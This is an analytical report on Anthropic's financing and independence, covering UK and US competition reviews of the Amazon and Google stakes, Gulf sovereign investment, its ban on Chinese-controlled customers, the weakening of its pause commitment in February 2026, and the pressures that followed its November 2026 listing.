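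*Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026), from the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, is about wider economic risk rather than investor control. The institute asked three researchers in December about the industry's circular structure and what a downturn would mean for the public. It argues that people who own no AI stocks would still bear some of the risk. If Amazon or Google got into trouble, Anthropic could lose a supplier, a lender and a source of new capital at the same time.

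### What competition authorities decided

Competition authorities in Britain and the United States have examined Amazon's and Google's ties to Anthropic, and neither country has ordered either company to end them.

In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority considered whether Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic counted as mergers that it could investigate. In September it decided that Amazon's did not, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the companies' combined share of supply was too small. It therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon could influence Anthropic. In November it closed the Google case after finding that Google had not acquired "material influence" over Anthropic. Material influence is the lowest level of control that counts under British merger law.

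The Google decision supports Anthropic's claim to independence, but the Amazon decision was based mostly on Anthropic's size. Anthropic is now much larger, so a comparable new deal might well qualify for review. Both decisions also predate the 2026 commitments, which have made Anthropic and its investors far more important to each other.

The US Federal Trade Commission studied both partnerships, along with Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Its staff reported in January 2025 that such deals could give the cloud companies consultation and control rights, a share of revenue, and sensitive information that competitors lacked. The deals also required AI developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services, which staff warned could make it harder for the developers to switch suppliers. The terms varied between partnerships, and the report did not accuse anyone of breaking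 the law.

In November 2024, after a judge had ruled that Google illegally monopolised online search, the US Justice Department proposed making Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower the company's value and make it harder to raise money. The department dropped the proposal in March 2025, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Anthropic's objection is some evidence that it depended on Google, because a company with easy access to other capital would have had less reason to object.

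Nonvoting stock has historically kept cloud companies' investments in AI developers outside formal merger review, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. Because companies identify their principal shareholders and related parties by their voting shares, Amazon and Google also fall outside the sections of Anthropic's prospectus that cover those groups, as Cape Fear Advisors points out. The prospectus describes their deals elsewhere, but without the disclosures that these sections require.

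Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, renewed her criticism in the week of the listing, telling Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Anthropic concedes part of the point. It describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

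### Anthropic's case for its independence

During the British reviews, Anthropic said that its partnerships did not reduce the independence of its governance or its freedom to work with others. Amazon and Google have no board seats or general votes. Each also risks losing Anthropic's next large contract to the other. A supplier that threatened to withhold chips over a safety policy would risk its revenue and the value of its own stake, and might gain very little.

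This is a good argument that neither company controls Anthropic. It is less convincing as an answer to commercial pressure, which either company can apply without having control. Anthropic's directors can lawfully refuse a supplier's demand, but they still have to decide whether refusing is worth the lost computing power or sales.

Lichtenberg, Cape Fear Advisors and Rijo examine these deals closely, and none documents a case in which Amazon or Google used its leverage to change Anthropic's safety policies or research. But they focus mainly on the financial terms, and a supplier could apply pressure in a private conversation that would never appear in a securities filing. Anthropic might also avoid a decision without being asked, because it expected a partner to object.

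## Gulf state investment and the pressure to raise capital

In July 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message and reported on it that month. Amazon and Google had brought Anthropic chips and customers as well as cash. The Gulf funds were offering mainly cash, so Amodei had to explain why Anthropic needed their money, and he was frank about the possible downsides of taking it.

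### The message to staff

According to WIRED, Amodei argued that $100 billion or more was available in the Middle East, and that staying at the frontier, among the companies with the most capable models, would be much harder without it. He also argued that rivals had already taken such money. EnterpriseAM notes that MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, had backed both OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI before it invested in Anthropic. Amodei added that Anthropic would accept only a narrow, purely financial investment, which would give the funds a return but no role in the company.

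Amodei said the investment would "enrich dictators" and called this a real downside. But he thought a business could hardly operate on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*).

Amodei also expected the investors to gain some soft power, because Anthropic would have a reason to please any fund that might invest in later rounds. He worried that the largest sums might be hard to raise without concessions. He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without making any, and to refuse if the investors asked for them.

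The last drawback was the charge of hypocrisy. Amodei replied that a company can, without contradiction, want a rule against something and still do it reluctantly once the rule has failed and everyone else is doing it.

Critics made the charge anyway. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted the message with Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's written principles for the model, which draw partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the plan an "ethical reversal" but thought the dilemma might be unavoidable for AI companies.

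Anthropic's fundraising in 2025 can fairly be called a reversal for seeking Gulf investment, although Abu Dhabi already owned part of the company. It had bought shares in the 2024 sale of FTX's stake, from which Anthropic excluded Saudi buyers. The proceeds of that sale went to FTX's creditors, whereas in 2025 Anthropic would receive the money itself and might want more later.

### Taking the money but not the data centres

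Amodei had argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies must "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world". Selling shares to Gulf monarchies is compatible with that if the buyers receive part of the profits but have no say over the terms.

Amodei distinguished selling shares from building large data centres in the Gulf, which he still opposed. A government with a data centre on its territory could seize the chips, try to steal the models on them, or threaten to cut the power, but owning shares would not let it do any of these things. He worried that authoritarian governments could use control over AI's supply chain to gain military power or leverage over democracies.

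Amodei's distinction between accepting Gulf money and building data centres in the Gulf is sensible, but part of his argument undermines it. If rivals' acceptance of Gulf money is a reason for Anthropic to accept it too, then rivals' data centres in the Gulf would be a reason for Anthropic to build there. To avoid this conclusion, Amodei has to show that the harms differ, and that the harm from data centres is bad enough that Anthropic shouldn't build them even if all its rivals do. His message gives reasons to think the harms differ, but it is less clear how much competitive disadvantage Anthropic would accept to avoid building there.

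Investors without votes can still have the soft power that Amodei described, since the prospect of future investment affects what the company wants to do. An executive who hopes to raise several billion dollars from a fund next year may avoid criticising its government this year, even if nobody asks them to. This influence could be strong even if the fund owned very little of Anthropic, because it depends on money the fund has yet to invest.

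A Gulf fund can gain influence by threatening to stay out of the next funding round only if Anthropic has few alternatives. If other investors would readily replace the money, the fund would lose an investment without influencing Anthropic. MGX's holdings in OpenAI and xAI make such a threat somewhat more credible, because MGX could put the money into a rival and still profit from AI.

### What Qatar and Abu Dhabi invested

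Anthropic named a Gulf state fund as an investor in each of its next three funding rounds:

| Round | Total raised | Valuation | Gulf investors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Qatar Investment Authority |
| Series G, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX, as a co-lead; Qatar Investment Authority |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX |

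Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had previously ignored. bne IntelliNews' *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025) reported that the size of Qatar's first investment was not disclosed.

In October, barely a month after the Series F closed, Amodei held funding talks with MGX's representatives on a tour of the Middle East, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Held Funding Talks With MGX During Mideast Tour* (2025). *Anthropic in funding talks with Abu Dhabi’s MGX, others in Middle East* (2025) reports that he and other executives also met political and business leaders in Qatar, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Anthropic was already discussing its next investment so soon after the last round, which supports Amodei's point about soft power.

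The only figure for MGX's investment predates the February deal. Bloomberg Law's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) cited anonymous sources who said MGX was in talks to provide "hundreds of millions of dollars". Anything under $1 billion would have bought less than 0.3% of Anthropic at the round's valuation. ShareCafe reported that three other investors, Coatue, GIC and Iconiq, had each committed more than $1 billion. MGX may have invested more than first reported, because the round grew to $30 billion and Anthropic (2026) named MGX as a co-lead.

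The final amount was still unknown when MENA TECH covered the deal. In May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Amazon's part of the round was $5 billion but gave no figure for MGX's.

MGX is close to the Emirati state. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi AI group G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala launched it in 2024, and that its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. It aims for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), so it could plausibly fund many more rounds. MGX has made no public demands. In a statement on the May round, quoted by The National (2026), it praised Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" and otherwise repeated Anthropic's own plans for the money.

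Anthropic's announcements of the three rounds mention no data centres or other concessions to the Gulf funds, and do not give the voting terms of the funds' shares. The announcements would be unlikely to disclose a private understanding, but there is no evidence of one.

The rounds also provide a rough test of Amodei's claim that Anthropic needed Gulf money. Anthropic raised $108 billion in the ten months after his message, about as much as he thought the whole region could offer. Some of that came from investments that technology companies had already promised, and American venture firms and Singapore's GIC led much of the rest. Unless the Gulf funds' undisclosed amounts were very large, Anthropic could probably have stayed at the frontier without them. Amodei couldn't have known this in July 2025, before annualised revenue reached $47 billion, but Gulf investors seem to have had less leverage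 by 2026 than he had feared.

The downside Dario Amodei was surest of, that Gulf investors would profit, did occur. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and at $900 billion in May, not counting the new money raised that month, so a stake bought in February had more than doubled in value within four months.

### Refusing Chinese-owned customers

Two days after naming Qatar's fund as an investor, Anthropic tightened its rules on who could buy from it. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred businesses more than 50% owned by companies based in places where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude, such as China, wherever those businesses operate. Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies under their control to share data or help intelligence services, whatever the employees prefer.

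Anthropic's ban on sales to Chinese-controlled firms was the first such limit by a US AI company, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reports that the ban could cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic was discussing about the same sum with MGX five months later. The policy is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for national security reasons, even when its competitors have not.

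It is less clear whether the policy fits with the Gulf investments. Anthropic's reasoning about Chinese companies suggests that it should treat MGX as an arm of the Emirati government, however friendly the individuals are. But the Chinese rule covers customers who use the technology and owners with majority control. MGX does not have majority control of Anthropic, and its shares give it no more access to the models than any customer has. Anthropic also singled out "adversarial nations", and the UAE and Qatar are American partners. The two policies are consistent if the aim is to keep AI away from America's adversaries, but much less so if it is to avoid helping authoritarian governments in general.

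### How much does Anthropic still need investors?

Many critics think the constant need for capital strains Anthropic's mission more than any particular investor does. A critique summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that fundraising and competition drive the company's practical decisions more than its formal safety rules do. The summary also includes an accusation that Anthropic hid non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. The accusation bears on whether outsiders can trust the company, but it isn't evidence that investors influenced a safety decision.

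One investor described Anthropic's spending to Semafor as "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), republished from the New York Times, predicted that the company would spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience as it burned billions of dollars.

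Mowshowitz, drawing on the prospectus, describes much healthier finances. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, and it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic had spent very little by October, but Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. Its October cash and the November share sale together come to about $250 billion, less than a third of those commitments. The rest has to come from customers or new investors. Anthropic can therefore turn down almost any single investor today, but it can't easily choose to grow more slowly.

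### The dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's clearest weakening of a safety commitment came in February 2026. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, tied a model's required safeguards to how dangerous its capabilities were. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under this first version, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

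Version 3.0 replaced that promise on 24 February. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as a set of more flexible responses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has sections on risk reports, external review and a safety roadmap, as well as recommendations for the industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

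Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

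Amodei had made the same argument about Gulf money seven months earlier, saying that abstaining alone achieves little when everyone else goes ahead. It can be a good argument, because a pause by one company might barely delay dangerous AI and leave the frontier to companies that care less about safety. But it could also justify dropping almost any commitment that puts a company at a disadvantage, since competitors will usually be willing to do without it.

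Any link between the February change and investors is inferred. Anthropic announced its $30 billion Series G twelve days before the new policy took effect, and investors benefit if the company is less likely to stop work. No published evidence shows that an investor asked for the change or made funding depend on it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that other AI companies have also retreated from safety pledges, which fits Anthropic's explanation that competition was the cause. But pressure from competitors and pressure from investors are difficult to separate, since competing is so expensive partly because investors keep funding it.

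The change could still make future investor pressure more effective. A board member defended it by writing that Anthropic should not be "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to steer toward them. A fixed rule would have let Anthropic tell its investors that it had no choice about pausing. Now its leaders must decide case by case, knowing what a pause would cost shareholders.

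### Public shareholders

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale of shares to suppliers raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* reports that the total reached about $119.5 billion after the banks bought extra shares. Nearly all of it went to Anthropic, and the rest went to existing shareholders who sold.

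The listing reduces Anthropic's dependence on any single fund, including MGX. Public investors can't threaten as a group to stay out of the next round, and they have little voting power against the founders. But their trading sets a share price every day. The shares sold for $83 and closed their first day at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They fell to roughly $82 a few days later and were above $110 on 1 December.

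Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that if safety decisions hurt Anthropic's profits, "the stock price will react", and investors will have reasons to apply pressure. Much of that pressure could come from inside the company. Each co-founder owns a stake worth more than $20 billion, and NPR puts the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million. Individual holdings must vary hugely, but delaying a model could cost many of the people making that decision a great deal of money. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the new wealth would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

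Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The company has also promised at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). These promises limit how much the founders gain personally from a high share price. But good causes now lose money when the price falls, so even someone with no interest in getting rich has a reason to care about it.

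Tallarita worries most that founders and employees could unite against the Trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model. NPR reports that dissolving the Trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of the shareholder vote. A falling share price might give founders, employees and investors the same reason to dissolve it.

The public benefit charter gives directors room to resist. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that such a charter is meant to avoid what happened at Twitter, where Elon Musk's offer was so high that the directors' duties to shareholders obliged them to sell. The charter does not guarantee that Anthropic's directors would resist, and Kreps thinks the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests a specific version of that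 test for investors: whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target.

Competition also puts pressure on Anthropic, whoever owns its shares. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as describing a core business plan of using AI to improve AI and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September over how it and its competitors were behaving. He said Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety, according to PBS (2026).

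At the Nasdaq ceremony, Amodei addressed the worry about commercial pressure. He said Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. He argued that the listing helped because a stronger financial position made it easier to do the right thing. With roughly $250 billion available, Anthropic can afford a delay better than it could have in 2025.

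But his promise sounds a lot like the one Anthropic removed from its policy nine months earlier, and it sets no threshold for judging whether the company has broken it. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic won't slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does the same. Shareholders who read both could reasonably expect Anthropic to delay a particular model it thought unsafe, but otherwise to keep up with its rivals.
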